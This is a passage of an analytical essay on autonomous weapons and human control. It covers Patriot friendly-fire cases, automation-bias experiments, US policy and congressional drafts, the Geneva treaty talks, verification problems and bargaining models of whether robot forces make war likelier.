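The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot in the rush. The limit that commanders had added after the first shooting depended on that knowledge. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the attack. Hawley considers this unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The reprimand would have held the officer responsible for the death, but not the people who had decided how to train the crews and which mode to use.

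The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed several failures. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were poorly connected to the rest of the air defence network. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries did not face the heavy missile attack that might have justified this approach.

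Patriot therefore shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements were against its own side, a rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The sentry gun on the village road has the same problem, because nearly everyone it detects is someone it should not shoot. The Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably successful.

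### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it, is called algorithm aversion. The Patriot crews are a striking example of automation bias, but two shootings are too few to establish how common it is.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained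 or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after its advice 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. People who were worse at the task also switched more often, from 18 percent of the time among those who got every practice question right to more than 25 percent among those who got every one wrong.

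These differences are modest, and the factors the researchers measured, taken together, explain very little of who switched. About half of the advice was good, and switching was the correct response to that half. The percentages therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

A newer experiment tested people more like those who would use such software in war. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it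 about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent.

Telling the cadets that the adviser had been extensively tested also made them switch nearly twice as often, but it made little difference to the civilians. Military training may be the reason, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, with 77 percent of practice answers right against the civilians' 52 percent, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

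Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is hard to accept because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45 percent would mean that people almost never took good advice. The count probably includes trials where participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

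Distrust of an automated system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

Neither experiment tested what happens when the machine fails to raise an alarm and the person therefore does nothing. At a guard post this may be the more important mistake, because an operator who has watched an empty road for two weeks has little reason to check whether the software has missed someone. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the Patriot shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is unreasonable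 to expect them to do it reliably. A twelve-minute survey of alert cadets provides little evidence about how people perform on long, uneventful watches.

### Fewer people for more machines

A strike by one small drone takes three to six people. Armies want to reduce that number, and Ukraine has a particularly strong reason to. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that its frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, wanted operators to work from anywhere in the country, and eventually wanted drones that needed no operators.

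Targeting staffs have already shrunk a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 people using the American Maven software performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff can still exercise control if the software only saves it from searching through footage, but not if the staff has to approve targets faster than it can check them.

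Ukraine's Avengers software, which scans drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. An article in The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may start to approve whatever the software recommends. However, if 20 analysts were always on duty, each would have almost 17 minutes per target. The weekly total is therefore weak evidence of overload without the number of analysts and the share of targets they reject. The article's best suggestion is to record that share and treat an approval rate of nearly 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign.

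Even an operator who has little to do on average can fall behind during an attack, when delays matter most. Suppose one operator watches over 100 sentry guns that must alert a person before firing. Each gun raises three alarms a day, as on the village road, and each alarm takes 30 seconds to check. The checks take only two and a half hours a day. But if the enemy attacks 20 posts at once, the operator won't reach the last alarm for nearly ten minutes.

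The guns' default setting determines what they do during those ten minutes. If they hold fire until the operator answers, like Patriot in semi-automatic mode, the army may lose some posts. If they fire unless the operator objects, as in automatic mode, they will attack people nobody has looked at. The army could keep extra operators ready for such moments, but most of them would be idle nearly all the time, and the army bought the guns so that it would need fewer people.

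An army with enough people and time to check its targets may still not be careful. Early reports about Lavender, the Israeli program that rated residents of Gaza, suggested that analysts had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders had control and used it to permit more mistakes.

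### A robot post after thirty days

An armed robot that guards a position for weeks tests all five conditions at once. The table compares a remotely operated gun with one that chooses its own targets and then loses contact with its operator.

| Condition | Operator fires the gun | Software fires it, day one | Software fires it, day thirty, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows what it will do | Yes, the operator aims it | Roughly, from tests | Less well, since snow, dirt or damage may affect the sensors |
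| Someone can judge each attack | From what the cameras show | Only in advance, for the area as a whole | No, and nobody knows who is nearby |
| It stays within limits | The operator decides when and where to fire | One road, one kind of target | The same road, but residents may have returned |
| Someone can stop it | The operator stops firing | By radio | Only by going there, within its range |
| Someone answers for it | The operator and the commander | The commander who switched it on | The same commander, who may have left the unit |

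The order also goes out of date. A commander may have good reason on day one to tell the gun to fire at anyone who comes up the road. By day thirty, villagers may have come home, friendly troops may have moved ahead of the post, or the two sides may have agreed to a ceasefire.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires being able to keep changing the goals and having a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. When an autonomous gun loses contact with its commander, the gun still has such a cycle, because it detects people, decides and fires, but the commander does not. The commander has lost control even though the gun has not rebelled or malfunctioned and may be doing exactly what it was told to do a month earlier.

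How long an order stays right depends on the place. Suppose events that would make the commander change the order happen at random, about once a month. The chance that the order is still right after *t* days is then *e*^(−*t*/30), which is 98 percent after 12 hours, 79 percent after a week and 37 percent after 30 days.

An obvious remedy is to let the order expire. The gun could stop firing after 12 hours unless someone looks at the site through its camera and renews the order. For 300 posts, that means 600 renewals a day. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours, which is a day's work for six or seven people.

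The bigger difficulty is that the enemy could then disarm the post by jamming it for half a day. A commander who fears this will want a longer period, perhaps a week, which makes the order more likely to go out of date before it expires. Renewal can also become a habit. Someone who has clicked "renew" 40 times while nothing happened may click it again without noticing that a farmer has entered the area.

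### Will control last?

People who expect human control to last argue that commanders want weapons that follow orders, and a gun that sometimes fires at its own side may be worse than no gun. The response to the Patriot shootings supports this. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. An Army briefing from July 2003 also recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

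The restriction did the Air Force little harm, however, because there were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery's crew to ask permission to fire, so the new rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Under heavy attack, commanders might well have left the batteries in automatic mode and accepted the risk to their own pilots.

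The Patriot missiles also killed people on the side that fired them. Commanders have less reason to give up a weapon whose mistakes kill the other side's civilians, and an army that doesn't much care whom it hits can still find such a weapon useful even if it often hits the wrong people. Russia, for example, had evidently not given up its error-prone target recognition software five months after the drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

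Engineers can build in limits, such as expiring orders or a fixed area of fire. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a US military research institute, proposes giving software more freedom to sort intelligence but requiring immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. CSIS found roughly this division in Ukraine in early 2025, when people still made the decisions to attack. But it attributed the lack of full autonomy mainly to technology that was not good enough, so Ukraine's willingness to keep people in charge had not been seriously tested.

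David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan expect competition to push people out of battlefield decisions. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026), they predict that machines will soon form units as large as a battalion and coordinate without human intervention, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

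They are probably right about air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Hawley, who is no enthusiast, agrees that defence against a large salvo of missiles needs this much automation. These weapons target drones and missiles, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone, though the Patriot crews did kill airmen whose aircraft they had mistaken for missiles.

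The argument is much weaker for guarding ground. A soldier walking at 5 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover a kilometre, so an operator who spots him at that distance has time to look carefully and ask a colleague. Even at 100 metres, the operator has more than a minute. The robot that guarded a crossroads for 45 days had a human operator throughout, and its unit says no Russians got past. The United States also attacked thousands of targets in Iran in 2026 with senior commanders approving the attacks. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven got information to those commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which sped up the attacks without taking the decision away from them. But Iran could not put the American command under the kind of pressure that China might.

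Control also erodes for reasons other than speed. Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode over 12 years without a serious rival, mostly because it had seemed to work in 1991. In Ukraine, the pressure to give up control comes largely from broken radio links and a shortage of soldiers. A Russian drone that picks its own target can still attack after jamming has cut off its pilot, even if it reacts no faster than a good pilot would.

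Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* quotes Petraeus and Flanagan as calling autonomy a "command-design problem" that requires new doctrine and new organisations. They do not want armies simply to hand everything over to machines. Commanders would exercise control mainly by writing good instructions in advance. That could work for an interceptor that flies for a few minutes, but a gun that guards a road for a month also needs someone who notices when the instructions no longer fit and can still reach the gun to change them.

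## National rules and treaty talks on human control

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons, so an American commander could not simply put such a gun beside a road and switch it on. The directive is probably the most detailed policy on these weapons that any major military power has published. President Donald Trump has ordered the department to rewrite it. Most other governments want a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons everywhere.

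### What the American directive requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Most of them must pass two senior reviews, and at each one two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to agree. Developers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further input from an operator.

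These limits are looser than they sound. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a gun could guard a village road for a month if the commander intended that and the tests supported it. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons went through these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews are.

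The last revision, in 2023, lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to help developers through them. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) thought the department wanted to make these weapons easier to field. That seems plausible, since developers are more likely to get through the tests if they know exactly what is required.

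The Pentagon also has broader guidelines for responsible AI, which its projects follow unevenly. Congressional auditors surveyed officials from 10 of its more than 300 AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a gun on a month-long watch would most need monitoring after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

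### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a yearly review after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December, though it may have issued one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some lawmakers may know about an unpublished update.

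Without the new text, the best guide to what might change is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and correct it when needed. A gun doesn't meet that definition while it is out of contact with its commander. But the definition doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand.

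The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders do not know whether the annex covers weapons. If it does, the public could read the new directive without learning all the rules.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. An ally that was attacked might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give enemies a reason to trick an autonomous weapon into attacking one. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk. The worry is reasonable, since decoys and disguises already fool targeting software in Ukraine. He had received no answer about a week after sending the letter, according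 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack, because the directive's senior reviews are for weapons that need no such approval. According to passages that NDTV carried from the military's revised targeting doctrine, faster warfare and adversaries' progress may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems" in the future.

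Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and on the automation bias experiments, is less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that hit their own troops, but that did not prevent the Patriot shootings.

The Pentagon has gone ahead with its plans for the weapons without waiting for the new rules. On 1 October the Army ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and resupply boats so that units get them by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported on new deadlines for the planned command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

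### The Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Pentagon's directive into its draft of the annual defence bill. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer change those rules on its own, as it can with a directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

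Most of the committee's text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) requires personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons in use. Taken literally, that would rule out leaving a gun switched on after jamming cuts its link to its operators. But the Pentagon could argue that a weapon complies if it has a working radio and someone normally watches the screen. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

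The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion but covers more kinds of software. It would have the department extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover some of the command software that the directive arguably misses.

Congress had not agreed on a final version by early October 2026. If it does not pass one before the new Congress meets in January, both drafts will lapse and lawmakers will have to start again.

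### Anthropic's refusal

A company that supplies the software can also set limits. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026).

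The Pentagon then blacklisted the company. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). NSPM-11 seems to be a response to the same dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies.

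The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army that relies on a supplier's permission could lose a weapon in the middle of a war. Starlink cut off Russian units' terminals in February 2026, for example. But "lawful" excludes very little in this case, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the main restraint on them is a directive that the Pentagon can change.

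The dispute probably has little direct effect on guns and drones. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Software that finds people and vehicles in images is much smaller than these models, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses a free program for this task. One company's refusal matters more for planning and command software. Claude reportedly helped the military organise about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Anthropic's two restrictions did not forbid this use as long as people chose the targets.

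### Russia, China, Ukraine and Israel

The other countries that are building or using such weapons have published much less. Russia's defence ministry released a short policy on military AI in 2022, and Russia has told the treaty talks that people should keep control of autonomous weapons. But it wants each state to decide what form that control takes, and says the control need not be direct. That position would permit almost any autonomous weapon, including a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch.

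China says it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 paper for the talks describes these weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout the task, they can't be stopped once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. A sentry gun that chose every target itself would be outside the ban if it had an off switch.

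Ukraine says that people still decide on every attack by its AI-guided drones. It was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites the Guardian. This position is notable because Ukraine would gain a lot from such weapons in the short run. But it has not had to follow such a rule, and its Octopus interceptors can already attack without human approval.

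Israel argues that existing laws of war are enough, and it has apparently published nothing like the American directive. The Israeli army's public account of Lavender describes a procedure for one kind of targeting, but does not cover what Israel would do with a gun that no longer had an operator.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

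In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the text heavily watered down and blames both countries. He campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but it is the most detailed.

The next month, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. A year earlier, 156 states had voted for a similar resolution and five had voted against it, including the United States and Russia. No state can veto such a resolution, but it is not binding.

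The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority supported a plan to finish a binding protocol by 2028, and that Russia held up the agenda on the first day.

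On the last night the majority gave up one demand after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning the text said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and its chief delegate said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations. By 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

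The conference's president confirmed that some unnamed delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. LB.ua reports that The Guardian also describes Russia as the main obstacle. The United States opposed binding rules too, but there is less evidence of what it blocked on the last night, and it may not have needed to block anything.

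States therefore have until 2028 to work out an instrument. The expert group can recommend making it a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this option was "still open", according to Anews. But the group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block that recommendation too. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The text would be stronger, but the countries with the most autonomous weapons would probably not join.

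### Why states disagree

The United States and Russia argue that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Both have also said at the talks that automation can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. A treaty written now might forbid defences that nobody objects to, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, or a rival might sign it and cheat.

The first argument is correct but resolves little. An army must already distinguish civilians from soldiers, but no rule limits how long a commander may leave a gun switched on before checking who lives nearby. The claim about precision is true in some places and false in others, as the calculation for the village road showed. A treaty could account for this by restricting where such guns may operate.

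Supporters of a treaty want it before armies come to rely on the weapons. Three campaign groups made this case in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) and added that the weapons make it harder to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow most missile defences but prohibit nearly every autonomous gun that guards ground against infantry.

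The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty could make it harder for them to buy finished weapons, but it would do little to keep them from getting cheap drones, small computers and free software.

### Could anyone check?

The same gun can be remote-controlled or autonomous. If its software already finds and tracks people, changing a setting may be enough to make it fire without waiting for the operator. Patriot batteries similarly had semi-automatic and automatic modes, and a photograph would not have shown which one the crew was using.

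There are several ways to check, and a cheating government could get around each of them.

| Check | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the hardware | Whether the weapon has a radio or cable, and how powerful its computer is | Remotely fired guns with tracking software carry the same parts |
| Read the software | Whether it can fire without a command | The army can install another version the next day |
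| Jam the link during a demonstration | Whether the gun holds its fire without an operator | It covers one gun on one day |
| Keep sealed records of attacks | Whether an operator sent the command to fire | A program could send the command |
| Examine wreckage | What the weapon carried in combat | Someone has to capture it, usually the enemy |

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann worked out a version of the sealed records in 2013. For each attack, the army would store the video and the operator's commands in a file, and give an international body a short code computed from it. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. Inspectors could then ask for the record of a suspicious attack without seeing the others, which matters because no army wants to hand over combat footage.

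Random checks of such records could be quite effective. If 2 percent of attacks had no operator, inspectors who looked at 50 records would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and 150 records would raise that to 95 percent. This assumes that armies keep honest records. An army could leave an attack out, though survivors might report it, and inspectors would then notice the missing code. A script that pressed the button in place of the operator would be much harder to detect.

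The best evidence so far has come from wreckage, such as that of the V2U and Molniya drones in Ukraine. Attack drones crash in enemy territory, where the other side can recover them, but a sentry gun stays with its owner. Inspectors would therefore seldom see one unless the owner let them or lost the position.

The ban on anti-personnel mines faced much the same problem. It forbids mines that go off when a person comes near, but allows ones that a soldier sets off by command. A Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is forbidden with a tripwire but allowed with a firing device that a soldier triggers. Governments accepted that the same mine could be used either way. The treaty relies mainly on members' annual reports and on campaigners who look for violations, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

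The Mine Ban Treaty has been less successful with countries that expect to need mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it. An autonomous gun that guards a border would appeal to them for the same reason.

Supporters of a treaty often point to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, before any army used them widely. Armies have largely complied, and both the United States and Russia joined, although the protocol has no inspections and allows laser rangefinders, which can also damage eyes. But states gave up little, since blinding a soldier has few advantages over shooting him. An autonomous weapon that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio is far more useful, and Russia has probably used such weapons already.

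### Rules for holding ground

The American directive, the Senate's draft and the Geneva mandate all deal with weapons and how they attack, not specifically with holding territory. A thousand robots guarding a province under remote control would not be autonomous weapons, however few people were left there. The law of occupation does apply to an army that holds enemy territory. It requires the army to keep public order as far as it can, but sets no minimum number of soldiers for doing so.

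The closest thing to a rule for machines that hold ground is in the convention's protocol on mines, revised in 1996. An army that lays anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism must put them in a marked and fenced area, have soldiers monitor it, and normally clear the mines before it leaves. States could require the same for autonomous guns. Inspectors could check a fence more easily than software, because a drone or satellite can photograph it. The rule would work for a strip of no man's land or a closed border, but not for the road into a village, which people have to use.

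## The argument that autonomous forces make war likelier and harder to stop

Autonomous weapons that obeyed every rule about targets and human control could still make war more common. Leaders might start wars more readily if they would lose robots instead of soldiers. Robot forces might also favor whoever attacks first so strongly that neither side dares to wait. And machines on opposite sides might react to each other so quickly that a small clash grows into a war before anyone can stop it.

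### Fewer dead soldiers

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that these weapons make wars politically easier to start. It optimistically assumes that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even then, the attacking country loses fewer of its own people, so its leaders face less anger at home over a war of aggression against a much weaker opponent. If the two sides are about equal, small clashes become more likely, and any of them could grow. More capable weapons make this worse because they can replace more soldiers.

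The argument depends first on robots keeping soldiers out of danger. In Ukraine they do this in some attacks, but infantry usually has to follow to hold whatever the robots take. For now, using robots puts far fewer soldiers' lives at risk in a raid than in an occupation.

The argument also assumes that soldiers' deaths hold leaders back, and how much they do varies a lot between countries. Russia has kept attacking in Ukraine even though hundreds of thousands of its soldiers have been killed or wounded. A ruler who can accept such losses doesn't need robots to start a war. Elected governments are usually more sensitive to casualties, and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes an emerging consensus among researchers that drones make leaders quicker to use force. But a leader willing to send a drone on a risky flight may not be willing to invade a country.

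Finally, the argument assumes that no other harm to the invading country would replace the deaths of its soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect other harm, because a country that can't kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the invader's civilians. Leaders who foresaw this would find a robot invasion less attractive, but they might well not foresee it.

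Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to send autonomous weapons into combat only alongside a significant number of people. An aggressor would then still have to risk its soldiers' lives, but so would a country defending itself, even when it could use machines instead. Ukraine seems very unlikely to accept this.

### Why cheaper wars are not automatically likelier

War destroys things that both sides value, so they could always do better by agreeing on the outcome beforehand instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this observation to work out when rational governments would fight anyway.

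Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory, and a deal would give A a share *x* of it, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War also causes losses of *a* for A and *b* for B, measured as fractions of the whole territory's value to each. If neither side likes or dislikes gambling, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than *p* − *a* to war. B prefers any deal in which its share, 1 − *x*, is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, so A must get less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war, and this range has width *a* + *b*.

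The table shows what happens when each side has an even chance of winning and robots reduce the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Who has the robots | A's cost | B's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |

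Even the narrowest range contains an even split, which both sides still prefer to war. Smaller losses from war therefore don't make rational governments fight if they agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal. But they change which deals governments will accept. If A holds 35 percent of the territory and then acquires robots, it would rather fight than keep that share, so B's best response is to give up some land. Robots could help a strong country take territory from a neighbour without a war in this way. If B has the robots instead, it can refuse demands that it would once have accepted.

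The narrower range becomes dangerous when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 57.5 percent and B thinks A's chance is 42.5 percent. With costs of 0.2 each, A insists on at least 0.375 and B will concede up to 0.625, so they can still agree. With costs of 0.05 each, A insists on at least 0.525 and B will concede only up to 0.475, so no deal satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than *a* + *b*, which is 40 percentage points when each side's costs are 0.2 and 10 when they are 0.05.

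Governments could try to settle such a disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians thought little of the Japanese army. They had no reason to believe Japan if it said its forces were good, and Japan might have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it.

Robot armies would probably make this problem worse. A parade can show how many robots an army has but not how good their software is, which could matter more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that Cold War inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an instrument that can distinguish AI systems this way. An army may not even know how well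 its own robots would fight, because many armies have never used theirs in a war.

It is much less clear that robots would reduce the cost of war from 0.2 to anything like 0.05. A war between robot armies could still destroy cities, power stations and trade. Between the United States and China, most of the expected cost comes from economic damage and the risk of nuclear war, so saving soldiers' lives would barely reduce it. Soldiers' deaths are a much larger part of the cost when a strong country attacks a weak one that cannot strike the attacker's cities. The argument that robots make war likelier is therefore stronger for unequal wars than for wars between great powers.

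The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. An American president who lost an election over casualties would share some of that harm, but sending robots instead of soldiers would remove this risk.

### The advantage of striking first

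Countries can also fail to reach a deal because neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can believe the other's. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because whoever is shot first may be unable to retaliate.

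Countries are in a similar position when striking first gives an advantage. Let A's chance of winning be *f* if A attacks first and *s* if B does. A will keep a deal only if its share is more than *f* − *a*, and B will keep it only if A's share is less than *s* + *b*. If *f* − *s* is greater than *a* + *b*, no share meets both conditions.

Suppose A and B are dividing a territory, and whichever side strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it. If war causes each side losses worth 20 percent of the territory, neither gains by attacking as long as A's share is between 40 and 60 percent. If those losses fall to 5 percent, A will attack unless it gets at least 55 percent, and B will attack unless A gets at most 45 percent. No division satisfies both, so the same first-strike advantage now rules out any stable deal. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but each could do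 better than that split by attacking by surprise, and each knows this about the other.

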